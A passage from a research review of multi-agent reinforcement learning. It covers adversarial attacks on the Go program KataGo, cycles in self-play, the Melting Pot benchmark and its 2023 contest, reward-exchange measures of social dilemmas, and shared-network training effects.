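| Original | 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Still, KataGo already plays much better than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and searching 10 million takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

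The attacker isn't a strong player. It loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, a Go program that beats professionals. KataGo's estimates of its chances of winning suggest a specific blind spot. In games KataGo lost to the attacker, the estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the attacker captured a group of its stones.

Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

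### Three defences and their failures

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94% of games even without search. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against this version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

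Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Attackers trained against each program won as follows:

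| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers used some form of the ring attack. The variants look similar to people, who can easily learn the defence, but a program that had learned to resist one variant often lost to the next. Another attacker found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and could not make the recapture it needed. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo searching 512 positions per move.

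The defences gave some protection, particularly when KataGo searched more positions. In *Beyond the Board*, the attacker with a 65% win rate against the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. In *Iterated adversarial training*, the separately trained attacker's win rate in the nine-round experiment fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions instead of 512. Defending against a known attack also took relatively little computing power. During the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defences. But new attackers still needed much less computing power to train than the programs they beat, and the 81% attacker used less than 5% of its victim's total.

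### Why self-play leaves holes

Self-play works in large part because it gives an agent an opponent of its own strength at every stage. It can go wrong in games where strategies beat one another in a cycle, such as rock-paper-scissors. An agent that always plays rock, and then repeatedly learns the best response to itself, switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. It improves against its latest opponent at every step but ends up just as exploitable as when it started. Learning algorithms that always pick a single best move can't do any better, because only a random mixture of moves is safe from exploitation.

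In Go, Wang and colleagues' attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. This cycle is a counterexample to an argument Wang and colleagues cite, that in real games cycles become rarer as players become more skilled, so that a stronger player simply beats a weaker one.

Another explanation for the weakness is that KataGo never played an opponent in training that would exploit it. Two copies of a program share the same blind spot, so neither learns to build a ring attack or recognise one. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since the ring attack also worked on a version of KataGo with a different kind of network. They haven't shown this directly, which would require a comparably strong Go program trained some other way.

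Two older methods are designed to escape cycles by remembering past strategies. In fictitious play, an agent repeatedly learns a best response to the average of all its earlier policies. Its latest policy in rock-paper-scissors is still a single move, but the average approaches a third of each. The double oracle method keeps a growing set of policies, finds the best mixture of them and adds a best response to that mixture:

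1. Start with rock. The best response is paper, so add paper.
2. With rock and paper available, the best mixture is always paper. The best response is scissors, so add scissors.
3. With all three available, the best mixture is a third of each. No response beats it, so the process ends.

In a large game, computing each best response takes a whole training run, and the guarantee holds only if that run finds the opponent's weakness. One such run against KataGo took about 14% of the compute originally used to train KataGo. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest methods of this kind for Go but did not test them in their studies.

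A cheaper option is to train against a varied population. Bansal and colleagues compared sumo agents that practised against only the latest version of their opponent with agents that also met older versions. When these agents played one another, their average win rates, with draws making up part of the remainder, were:

| Opponents during training | Humanoids | Ants |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
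| Versions from the latter half of training so far | 63% | 36% |
| All earlier versions | 35% | 50% |

Training against older versions of an opponent helped, but which versions worked best depended on the agent's body. The researchers suggest that very early humanoids are useless as opponents because they can't stand up, whereas an untrained ant still puts up some resistance. Training three policies together, each against the others and their past versions, also produced better humanoid wrestlers than training one policy alone, but made little difference for ants.

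In a recent comparison of over 7,000 training runs across five games, Rudolph and colleagues found that deep-learning versions of fictitious play and double oracle did not outperform simpler, well-tuned policy-gradient methods such as PPO in ordinary self-play. They suspect that earlier studies used settings with too little randomness, a problem in games where predictable players lose. The games are tiny compared with Go, but they calculated exploitability exactly, so their ranking doesn't depend on an attacker's skill.

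*GARIP* (2026) had to rely on trained attackers. In a zero-sum version of the Coin Game, attackers lost by about 11 points to agents trained with a reference policy that moved as the agents learned. Attackers won by about 8 points against agents trained with a fixed reference, which one of the best methods in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison also uses. The paper warns that an agent can look robust in this test just by being passive, so it also used board games, where every game has to end. In a board game that doesn't produce cycles, agents trained by plain self-play were the hardest to exploit, and new attackers won only 25% of games against them.

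## Do trained agents exploit strangers?

An agent can do well with the co-players it trained with and still exploit unfamiliar ones, or be exploited by them. Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games from DeepMind, tests for this by mixing agents that trained together with unfamiliar ones. In its 2023 contest, high scores often went to entries whose unfamiliar co-players did badly, and the scoring rule did not count those co-players' losses.

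### A game world plus a group of strangers

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) motivates the tests with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so its cars have to cope with unfamiliar cars and with one another.

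Each Melting Pot test, or scenario, combines a game world with a background population, a set of ready-made agents that fill some of the places in the game. The agents under test are the focal population. They can train in the game world without limit, but they first meet the background agents in the test itself, where they can't update their policies. If m of the players are focal agents, with returns R₁ to R_m, the population's score is

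(R₁ + … + R_m) / m.

The background agents' returns don't count. Scenarios differ mainly in who is in the majority:

- In resident tests, focal agents outnumber background agents. These test whether a group's way of cooperating survives a few strangers.
- In visitor tests, background agents are the majority, and a newcomer has to adapt to what they do.
- In universalization tests, copies of a single focal policy fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

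The universalization test reveals free-riders as well as groups that rely on a fixed division of labour. In a game where agents produce food by keeping two chemical cycles running, one group averaged 238 points when its members played together but only 1.5 in the universalization test.

To build a background agent, designers choose a behaviour and train an agent with a reward for it, such as points for collecting "defect" tokens. For more complex behaviour, they train a network to pursue several goals on command and write a short script that switches between them. One such agent in Cleanup cleans the river only while others are cleaning. The designers then watch each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and reject any that don't behave as intended. Some of the most aggressive background agents were never rewarded for attacking but became aggressive by training alongside agents that were.

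For comparison, Leibo and colleagues trained "exploiters", selfish agents that practise directly on a single test scenario for up to a billion steps. Like the new agents that researchers train against a frozen policy, an exploiter approximates a best response. Its score is usually the top of the scoring scale, 1, and the score of an agent that acts at random is the bottom, 0. An exploiter does not necessarily exploit anyone, since the best response to some strangers is to cooperate.

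### Selfish and shared-reward agents in the 2021 tests

Leibo and colleagues trained agents in 21 games with three learning algorithms. They trained one version of each algorithm on individual rewards and, except in zero-sum games, another on a reward shared by the group. Across more than 80 scenarios, the agents trained on individual rewards scored higher overall. The table gives average returns in three social dilemmas for V-MPO, the algorithm with the best overall average.

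| Game and co-players | Selfish agents | Shared-reward agents | Exploiter | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, own group | 7.3 | 18.6 | – | 0.9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, visiting seven cooperators | 21.3 | 6.0 | 55.7 | 1.9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, six residents with two defectors | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 0.5 |
| Cleanup, own group | 0 | 189 | – | 0.1 |
| Cleanup, three visitors with four altruistic cleaners | 281 | 355 | 723 | 69 |
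| Cleanup, four residents with three free-riders | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Open orchard, own group | 16.3 | 65.7 | – | 30.0 |
| Open orchard, fourteen residents with two over-harvesters | 16.2 | 24.5 | 16.1 | 10.1 |
| Open orchard, ten residents with six over-harvesters | 15.9 | 13.4 | 16.5 | 2.3 |

Shared-reward agents did much better than selfish ones in all three games when they played with their own group. In the orchard, selfish agents collected only about half as many apples as agents that acted at random. But the shared-reward agents lost most of their advantage when two over-harvesters joined, and they did worse than selfish agents when six joined. The over-harvesters also fired their beams often, so the agents they joined lost playing time as well as apples.

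According to the paper, only shared-reward agents learned policies significantly better than random ones in Cleanup. This is true when agents play with their own group. Selfish agents couldn't keep a river clean themselves, but they earned four times as much as random agents when they visited altruistic agents that cleaned it. This did the cleaners little harm, because they rarely ate apples.

Exploitation is clearer in the grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is played with tokens and a beam. A selfish agent that visited seven constant cooperators earned more than three times as much as a shared-reward agent did. The selfish agent had learned to defect in its own group, and the same behaviour earned more among cooperators, so it didn't need to recognise the strangers as easy targets.

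Leibo and colleagues attribute the shared-reward agents' poor test results in several games to their having learned only to cooperate, which let defectors exploit them. Exploitation can't be the whole explanation, because the shared-reward agents earned 18.6 with one another and only 6.0 among seven strangers that also cooperated.

The rules of the game may explain some of the difference. After each interaction, the player with the lower payoff left the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. If the payoffs were equal, the player that had fired the beam stayed. A group's total reward is much the same whichever of two cooperators leaves, so shared-reward agents had little reason to learn to fire first. When they played with strangers that did fire first, they could have spent much of the episode out of the game. The removal rule also favoured defectors, which stayed in the game and kept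 their tokens after exploiting a cooperator.

Exploiters did badly where they had to show restraint. They earned nothing in Cleanup with three free-riders, and in the orchard they collected no more than ordinary selfish agents. Several exploiters played together in these tests, so they faced a social dilemma among themselves. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards within their group might set a better upper limit. In some competitive games, exploiters failed because the background agents were too strong for an untrained agent to learn against.

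### What happens to the background agents

The 2021 paper also proposed two secondary measures of how a focal population affects strangers: the background agents' average return, and Perolat and colleagues' equality measure with negative returns counted as zero. Neither measure affected the main score.

Background agents generally earned more with shared-reward agents than with selfish ones. Exceptions included the cooking games, where shared-reward agents had learned too little to be useful partners. In Chicken, shared-reward agents greatly raised the background agents' average return but made individual returns slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues suggest that returns were less equal because some background agents found a shared-reward agent to exploit and others didn't.

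*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. It also added roles, so players in the same game can have different abilities or rewards, as predators and prey do. Selfish agents still scored higher overall.

In the new version, both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games also leave for the same length of time after an interaction (50 steps in the eight-player games), so a defector no longer gains extra time in play. Shared-reward agents did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma this time. The new rule may have helped them, but Agapiou and colleagues also changed the training settings and some of the scenarios.

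Some scenarios in both versions reward agents for taking advantage of strangers. In one Coin Game scenario, for example, the partner always shows restraint, so a greedy agent scores highest. In another game, agents can triple the value of tokens by giving them away, and a focal agent can keep accepting gifts from generous strangers without returning any. In Territory, where players earn points by painting walls in their own colour, a visitor among eight inactive agents can remove them all and claim the whole map. A high score in these scenarios shows that an agent adapted to its co-players, but not that it cooperated with them.

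The scoring scale can also make selfish agents look better than they are. Suppose that in the Coin Game a random agent averages −100 points, the best reference agent averages 20, and two greedy agents playing together average 0 each. If the scale sets the random agent at 0 and the best reference agent at 1, the greedy agents score 0.83. Agapiou and colleagues found this problem in their own results. Every algorithm they tested appeared to do well in the Coin Game, but none had learned to cooperate.

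### The 2023 contest

The Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind organised a contest in 2023 to encourage research on agents that cooperate with strangers. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, agents would have to cooperate to get a high average return, for example by punishing defectors or coordinating on outcomes that were good for the group. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report that more than 600 people took part. The contest used four games:

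| Game | Players | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 8 | Defecting pays more in each interaction |
| Cleanup | 7 | Someone has to clean the river |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Berries ripen faster if most plants are one colour, but players prefer different colours |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Players can invade one another's rooms |

Teams could train or program their agents however they liked. In the first stage, 73 teams submitted agents for 22 public scenarios. The organisers then prepared 51 held-out scenarios and gave teams their scores on 12 of these, chosen at random, while they could still change their agents. For the final, 23 teams each selected up to three earlier submissions, which the organisers tested on all 51 scenarios. The test was not fully held-out, because teams had already received feedback from 12 of the scenarios.

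Tešić and colleagues report that each final submission played 80 episodes per scenario, except eight weaker ones that played 20. According to AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, the organisers rescaled the focal agents' average return in each scenario so that the worst reference agent scored 0 and the best scored 1. They then averaged these scores within each game, and averaged the four game scores to get the final result.

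Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1, the level of the best reference agents. The ranking stayed the same when Trivedi and colleagues discarded the best and worst quarters of episodes, so a few unusual episodes did not determine it.

The winning team, Marlshmallows, wrote its policies by hand instead of training them. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how the team's agents recognised one another in Territory. Each began the game with the same sequence of turns and shots from its painting beam, and treated a neighbour as an outsider if it didn't do the same. When two agents met later, they fired the painting beam as a greeting. An agent that fired it more than eight times had to be an outsider, because there were only eight other players to greet.

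The Marlshmallows agents then claimed unpainted walls and walls that outsiders had painted. They attacked outsiders within reach, avoided their line of fire and exploited the delay between their shots. From step 70, they broke through walls to find more territory. Two hits remove a player from Territory for the rest of the episode and free all its walls, so a successful early attack can benefit the attacker for hundreds of steps.

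In Cleanup, the winning agents lined up along a wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others harvested apples. A cleaner switched to harvesting if it had recently seen enough other players in the water, so strangers that cleaned could take over its work. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the winning agents preferred "defect" tokens with insiders and outsiders alike.

Other teams also saw an advantage in treating insiders and outsiders differently. MeltingTeam thought the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with focal agents and defect against background agents. The two were hard to distinguish in the game's images, so the team trained its agents to cooperate with everyone. A team called rookie also wanted its agents to treat the two groups differently. In Territory, its agents started by painting certain walls to help them recognise one another.

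Trivedi and colleagues compared the returns of focal and background agents for the top 12 teams. Teams whose focal agents earned high returns often left the background agents with little, especially if the teams used hand-written policies. In one recorded case, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory.

The recording alone doesn't prove that the two agents exploited the outsider, because lone outsiders in the public Territory scenarios were either aggressive or inactive. Removing an aggressive agent may be self-defence, and an inactive agent has no return to lose. The low background returns are stronger evidence of harm because they come from many episodes, although some of those episodes also involved hostile strangers.

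### How recognising outsiders changes the ranking

The score counted only the focal agents' returns, so a team lost nothing directly by hurting outsiders. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because indiscriminate aggression also hurts other focal agents. Suppose six focal agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with two outsiders that always cooperate, and every agent meets each of the others equally often. With payoffs of R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, the averages per interaction are:

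| Focal agents' policy | Focal average | Outsiders' average | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Defect against everyone | 1.86 | 0.43 | 1.50 |
| Cooperate with insiders, defect against outsiders | 3.29 | 0.43 | 2.57 |

A focal agent that defects only against outsiders gets a payoff of 3 from each of the five other focal agents and 4 from each of the two outsiders, an average of 23/7, or 3.29. Each outsider gets 0 from each of the six focal agents and 3 from the other outsider, an average of 3/7, or 0.43.

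The contest's scoring rule would rank the population that defects only against outsiders above the one that cooperates with everyone. Averaging scores over all eight players reverses that order. Each focal agent gains 0.29 points per interaction by defecting only against outsiders, and each outsider loses 2.57.

Defecting against everyone comes last under either rule. The focal score therefore encourages agents to cooperate in this test if they can't tell insiders from outsiders. If insiders can recognise one another, they can keep the benefits of cooperation and exploit only the outsiders. Trivedi and colleagues assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between the two groups, and they did not allow for hand-written policies.

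The final score also let teams make up for poor results in one game with very good results in another. A population that scores 2.4 in one game and 0.6 in the other three averages 1.05, and so ranks above one that scores 1 in all four. The top two teams did very well in a few games and very badly in others.

Trivedi and colleagues concluded from the contest that hand-written policies were more closely fitted to the focal score than trained ones. They thought that ranking teams separately in each game would have prevented a team from winning by doing well in only a few games, and that more varied test scenarios would also have helped. They also thought that using several measures of social welfare would have better discouraged antisocial behaviour.

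Tešić and colleagues suggest that at least one top team, whether it used trained or hand-written policies, may have concentrated on scenarios that didn't require prosocial abilities. High scores could therefore come from this choice of scenarios as well as from exploiting outsiders.

### The case for scoring focal agents alone

Agapiou and colleagues chose the focal average as their main score because it is easy to interpret and works in every game. Adding up all players' returns would create a different problem, because the total is always zero in a zero-sum game, however well or badly the focal agents play.

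Ranking agents by combined total can also reward them for letting others exploit them. If a focal agent cooperates with a constant defector, it gets 0 and the defector gets 4, for a total of 4. If the focal agent defects too, each gets 1, for a total of 2. The exploited agent would also rank higher by the background agents' return. Ranking by the focal score instead favours agents that protect themselves, which is part of what a test with strangers should measure.

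Total return can also fail to show exploitation. Suppose three players each earn 30 points in a territory game. If two of them remove the third early on and get 45 each, the total is still 90 and the average is still 30, but the third player's return falls from 30 to 0. The total would fall only if the fighting also destroyed walls or wasted time.

These problems are a reason to report the background agents' return beside the focal score, as both Melting Pot papers and the contest's organisers propose. A low background return still wouldn't prove exploitation, so researchers would also need a replacement test, this time swapping in a whole population that cooperates with cooperators. Reporting results separately for cooperative and hostile strangers would help to distinguish exploitation from self-defence.

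*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the successor contest for language-model agents, which again included both kinds of stranger. For simulations of human societies, *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) proposes testing instead whether a population contains conditional cooperators, free-riders and punishers in proportions similar to those among people, so a large harvest would not be enough to pass.

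## How much of the behaviour comes from the design of the environment and the training?

Selfish play is evidence about incentives only if the game rewards it. Agents may also play selfishly because they failed to discover that cooperating would earn them more, or because a detail of the training pushed them toward defection. Their behaviour depends on how fast apples regrow, how long agents are removed from play, where the walls are and how the game is scored, as well as on less visible choices, such as whether agents share a neural network. A benchmark's designers need to show that individual and group interests conflict in it, and how strongly, before anyone can draw conclusions from selfish play.

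### How much self-interest a group can afford

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, measure the strength of the conflict by letting agents exchange rewards. In the simplest version, each agent keeps a share s of what it earns and divides the rest equally among its n − 1 co-players. Agent i then ends up with

R′ᵢ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σⱼ Rⱼ,

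where the sum runs over the co-players. The self-interest level is the largest share agents can keep while cooperation remains the better choice for each of them, whatever the others do.

In the prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, an agent's reward after the exchange is:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 | 0s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 4s |
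| **Agent defects** | 4s + 0(1 − s) = 4s | s + (1 − s) = 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is better against a cooperator if 3 is greater than 4s, and better against a defector if 4 − 4s is greater than 1, where s is the share of its own reward each player keeps. Both conditions hold when s is below 3/4, so two selfish players need to give away just over a quarter of their rewards. The threshold is 2/3 for both Chicken with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0 and a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 1. Players must therefore exchange a larger share of their rewards to resolve those games, even though Chicken involves only greed and the Stag Hunt only fear, while the prisoner's dilemma involves both.

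Adding players can sharply lower s, the share of their own rewards that players can keep while still benefiting from cooperation. Suppose each of n players has a dollar and can put it into a fund that triples the money and divides it equally among them. Contributing pays only if s is below 3/n, so players can keep nearly three quarters of their rewards in a group of four but less than a tenth in a group of thirty. The effect of group size depends on how the players affect one another, however. Willis and colleagues found other games in which cooperation need not become harder as the group grows, provided the players can choose who receives their rewards.

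### Estimating the level in a grid world

A grid world has no payoff table to calculate from. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, therefore estimated the level by training agents in three Melting Pot games:

1. They trained a single agent on its own reward, then added players one at a time until the game was full. This gave the agents time to learn the game and to settle into selfish habits.
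2. They lowered s in nine steps, from a setting where an agent's own reward counted 20 times as much as a co-player's to one where the two counted equally. Each step lasted 9,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.
3. They took the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total they had measured.

The test is demanding because the agents start with selfish habits. If they abandon those habits at a given s, selfish play is probably no longer stable at that value.

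The shares are hard to compare between groups of different sizes, because each agent in a larger group divides what it gives away among more players. The last column of this table therefore shows the weight of a co-player's reward relative to the agent's own.

| Game | Players | Self-interest level | Weight of a co-player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (3, 0, 4, 1) | 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
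| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29–0.33 | 0.33–0.40 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25–0.29 | 0.40–0.50 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | Not a dilemma | – |

By share, the orchard game Commons Harvest looks far harder than the prisoner's dilemma. By weight, it is about as hard.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents that kept 33% of their rewards collected an average of 295 apples between them. When they kept 29%, they collected 540. The standard deviation across runs fell from 171 to 45, which suggests that at 33% some groups had already recovered while others were still stripping the trees.

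The difference between Commons Harvest and Clean Up is less certain. In Clean Up, groups that kept 29% did worse than the best groups, with a p-value of 0.06. Willis and colleagues counted groups as doing worse if the p-value was below 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, both games would have the same estimated level.

The level also depends on where training starts. Agents that had only played alone learned to cooperate at a slightly higher s than the estimated level, though more slowly. The estimate is therefore closer to the level needed to break an established selfish habit than to the level needed to prevent one.

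In the first stage of training in Commons Harvest, groups of two to four selfish agents harvested well in all five runs, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven. The agents were equally self-interested at every group size. In larger groups, however, each bore a smaller part of the future loss when it took an apple, and more of them competed for the same trees. Researchers would have missed the collapse if they had tested only four agents, and might have blamed the learning algorithm if they had tested only seven.

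Part of the shortfall came from poor coordination rather than selfishness. Even with a fully shared reward, seven agents together collected less than one agent did alone. They would all have been better off if one had followed its single-player policy while the other six waited in a corner.

### A game that only looked like a dilemma

Externality Mushrooms seems to reward selfishness by design. A red mushroom gives 1 point to whoever eats it, while a green one gives 2 points split equally among all five players, or 0.4 each. Agents trained with PPO in the full group ate almost only red mushrooms, although everyone would have earned more if they had all eaten green ones.

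Exchanging rewards did not raise the group's total. Willis and colleagues traced this to the regrowth rule, under which eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms leaves more of them for its co-players, and it gets a share of the reward each time they eat one. Over a whole episode, eating green was generally the better choice even for an agent maximising only its own reward.

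The selfish agents seemed greedy because they had failed to learn the more profitable policy, whose benefit came many steps later, from what other players ate. Agents that began alone and gained co-players one by one did learn it while still training on their own rewards. With fewer players, each share of a green mushroom is larger, so the benefit is easier to discover.

### Nine environments in SocialJax

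SocialJax, the suite by Guo and colleagues, contains nine environments, mostly rebuilt from Melting Pot. The researchers drew a Schelling diagram for each and found fear or greed in all nine. They also varied the weight on a co-player's reward from 0, where agents learn only from their own reward, to 1, where all agents learn from the group's reward. The table gives the group's return at each weight. Bold marks the smallest weight at which the return was at least 95% of the best.

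| Game | Main motive to defect | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Fear | 39 | 93 | **162** | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest, open | Fear | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | **420** |
| Harvest, two rooms with one entrance each | Fear | 71 | 191 | 311 | **323** | 338 |
| Harvest, two rooms with two entrances each | Fear | 69 | 136 | 292 | **328** | 342 |
| Clean Up | Greed | 0 | 1,260 | **1,780** | 1,310 | 970 |
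| Coop Mining | Greed | 446 | **727** | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | Fear | 232 | 342 | **415** | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | Fear | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | **505** |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Greed | 144 | 233 | **260** | 226 | 227 |

Every group did better when agents shared some of their reward, but sharing more did not always help. In Clean Up, groups with a weight of 0.5 earned almost twice as much as groups with a fully shared reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for everyone's apples struggles to learn which of its own actions helped, and can also benefit from others' work while doing nothing.

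The behaviour measures don't explain that gain. Agents cleaned about 107 river tiles with the best exchange and 110 with a fully shared reward, so the extra apples must have come from something other than the amount of cleaning. In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, agents with the best exchange picked up fewer "cooperate" tokens than selfish agents (50 versus 59) but earned far more. An agent's move in that game depends on the mixture of tokens it holds, so a count of one kind doesn't measure how cooperatively it played.

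The diagrams also do not match the games' intended designs, so a designer's label is a poor guide to why agents defect. Guo and colleagues classify Coins as a prisoner's dilemma, Mushrooms as a form of Chicken and Coop Mining as a Stag Hunt. But their diagrams for Coins and Mushrooms show fear without greed, the pattern of a Stag Hunt, while the diagram for Coop Mining shows mainly greed.

Results for one version of a game do not carry over reliably to another. For Clean Up, the best weight in SocialJax agrees with the estimate from Melting Pot. For the open orchard, a weight of 0.5 achieved only two thirds of the best return in SocialJax, although 0.4 was enough in Melting Pot. In the Melting Pot diagram for the orchard, an agent always got a higher return by defecting, whereas in the SocialJax diagram it did better by showing restraint if all the others did. The two studies used different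 maps and training procedures, and took their cooperative policies from agents trained with different amounts of exchange.

Mushrooms is the hardest case to interpret because it shows a dilemma in SocialJax but not in Melting Pot. The SocialJax version has its own regrowth probabilities, and an agent can't move for 10 to 20 steps after eating, depending on the mushroom's colour. These rules may have created a real dilemma. But Guo and colleagues don't report training selfish agents with co-players added one at a time, the procedure that revealed the learning failure in Melting Pot. Until someone tries this, the low return of 232 could be due to either selfish incentives or poor learning.

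SocialJax makes such checks much faster. A billion steps of Coins took less than three hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 150 or 1,300 hours for Melting Pot's version, depending on the training software. Training on Clean Up was roughly 50 to 140 times faster. The gain comes from running thousands of games in parallel, since a single copy of a SocialJax game is slower than the original. The comparison is imperfect because Melting Pot agents process images, while SocialJax agents receive a grid of numbers.

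Testing nine levels of reward exchange in the 2025 study took 810 million training steps per game for only five seeds, and its researchers said that limited computing power had prevented a more thorough search. At SocialJax's speed, researchers could repeat the estimate with dozens of seeds, or for every combination of group size and regrowth rate. Testing closely spaced weights matters because behaviour can change abruptly. In the open orchard, a weight of 0.25 raised the return only from 67 to 70, so researchers who tested only that weight would have concluded that exchanging rewards doesn't help.

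### Reading the past from the board in the Coin Game

The Coin Game remains a standard test of reciprocity, and Lee and colleagues included it in their 2026 tournament. To reciprocate, an agent needs to know how its co-player has behaved. In the version that Khan and colleagues examined, the agent can often see this from the current board, because a new coin appears at random as soon as a player takes one.

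A replacement coin can appear under two players who have just gone for the same coin, which was the wrong colour for one of them. Khan and colleagues put the probability of the same arrangement arising by chance at 0.12%, and say this can happen only at the start of an episode.

An agent can therefore learn a rule such as "when the board looks like this, take the other player's coins" without remembering anything. It would still punish a recent defection, which is a kind of reciprocity. But it could not respond to a defection that left no trace on the board, and the behaviour might disappear in a game where the board shows less about past moves.

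The memoryless shaping agent that did so well in the Coin Game did worse than Shaper, which has a memory, in two other games. One was repeated matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The memoryless agent gained nothing there, while Shaper won an average of 0.9 points a round. In the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, the memoryless agent earned 16 points an episode and Shaper earned 22.

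This weakness affects only some claims about the game. When researchers train agents and see them cooperate with cooperators and resist defectors, they need a comparison with memoryless agents before concluding that the trained agents have learned to keep track of a co-player's conduct. Lerer and Peysakhovich's retaliating agent needs no such comparison, because they built it to keep a running total of its co-player's gains.

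Changing the game can help too. In SocialJax, coins appear at a low rate on empty squares, so a replacement no longer lands under the players, although other clues may remain. A separate problem is that practised agents can stop beginners from learning by taking every coin. Khan and colleagues found that beginners learned better against practised agents when each agent saw the board from its own position instead of from a fixed overhead view.

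### One network or many, and how much exploration

Researchers often train all agents with one neural network to save computation. Each agent acts on its own observations, but every agent's experience updates the same policy. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) tested how this affects cooperation among 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid.

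Each agent repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection gave each 0. If only one player defected, it got 1 + D and the other got −D, with D between 0.10 and 0.40. The shared Q-network took as input only the last moves of the agent and its neighbours. Agents used Boltzmann exploration, in which a "temperature" sets how often they try the action that looks worse. The temperature fell during 95,000 steps of training, and the researchers then measured cooperation for 5,000 steps with learning switched off.

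Cooperation fell as exploration during training increased, even with the same payoffs. With D = 0.25, cooperation was fairly high when the average temperature in the first half of training was at most 0.2, and it declined steadily at higher temperatures. All agents had the same low temperature of 0.10 in the final test, so the difference came from what they had learned rather than from random moves during the test. Each result is an average over 30 seeds.

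Some of the groups that Weng and Lee classed as collapsed may have been nearly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so the collapses don't show that exploration taught the agents to prefer defection. As exploration increased, the difference between the Q-values of the two actions shrank toward zero. At a temperature of 0.10, an agent picks the action with the higher Q-value 73% of the time if the values differ by 0.1, but only 52% of the time if they differ by 0.01. A nearly indifferent agent therefore cooperates in about half of its moves, and Weng and Lee counted a group as collapsed if it cooperated in less than 55%.

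The researchers attribute the collapse to forcing one network to learn from agents in different situations. To test this, they randomly divided the agents into ten groups, each with its own network. The payoffs at which cooperation collapsed then no longer worsened steadily as exploration increased, and partly recovered when exploration was high. But these agents cooperated much less to begin with, so the researchers had to lower the threshold for collapse from 55% to 15%.

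A shared network may favour cooperation in one respect, because all the agents change together, as do self-play Q-learners that act from a single table. An agent with its own network risks being the only one to become more cooperative.

When the network received both the current temperature and a measure of training progress, cooperation no longer fell as exploration rose. Either signal alone gave uneven results. Having four cooperating neighbours can mean different things early and late in training, and the original network had no input indicating the stage of training.

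Sharing a network does not always affect learning. Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents in SocialJax and found almost identical learning curves with shared and separate networks. A shared network can still hide a division of labour, since agents with the same policy behave differently only if their observations differ. Willis and colleagues used separate networks for this reason. In Clean Up, one of their agents became a full-time cleaner after the group began exchanging rewards.

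### Multiplying the rewards

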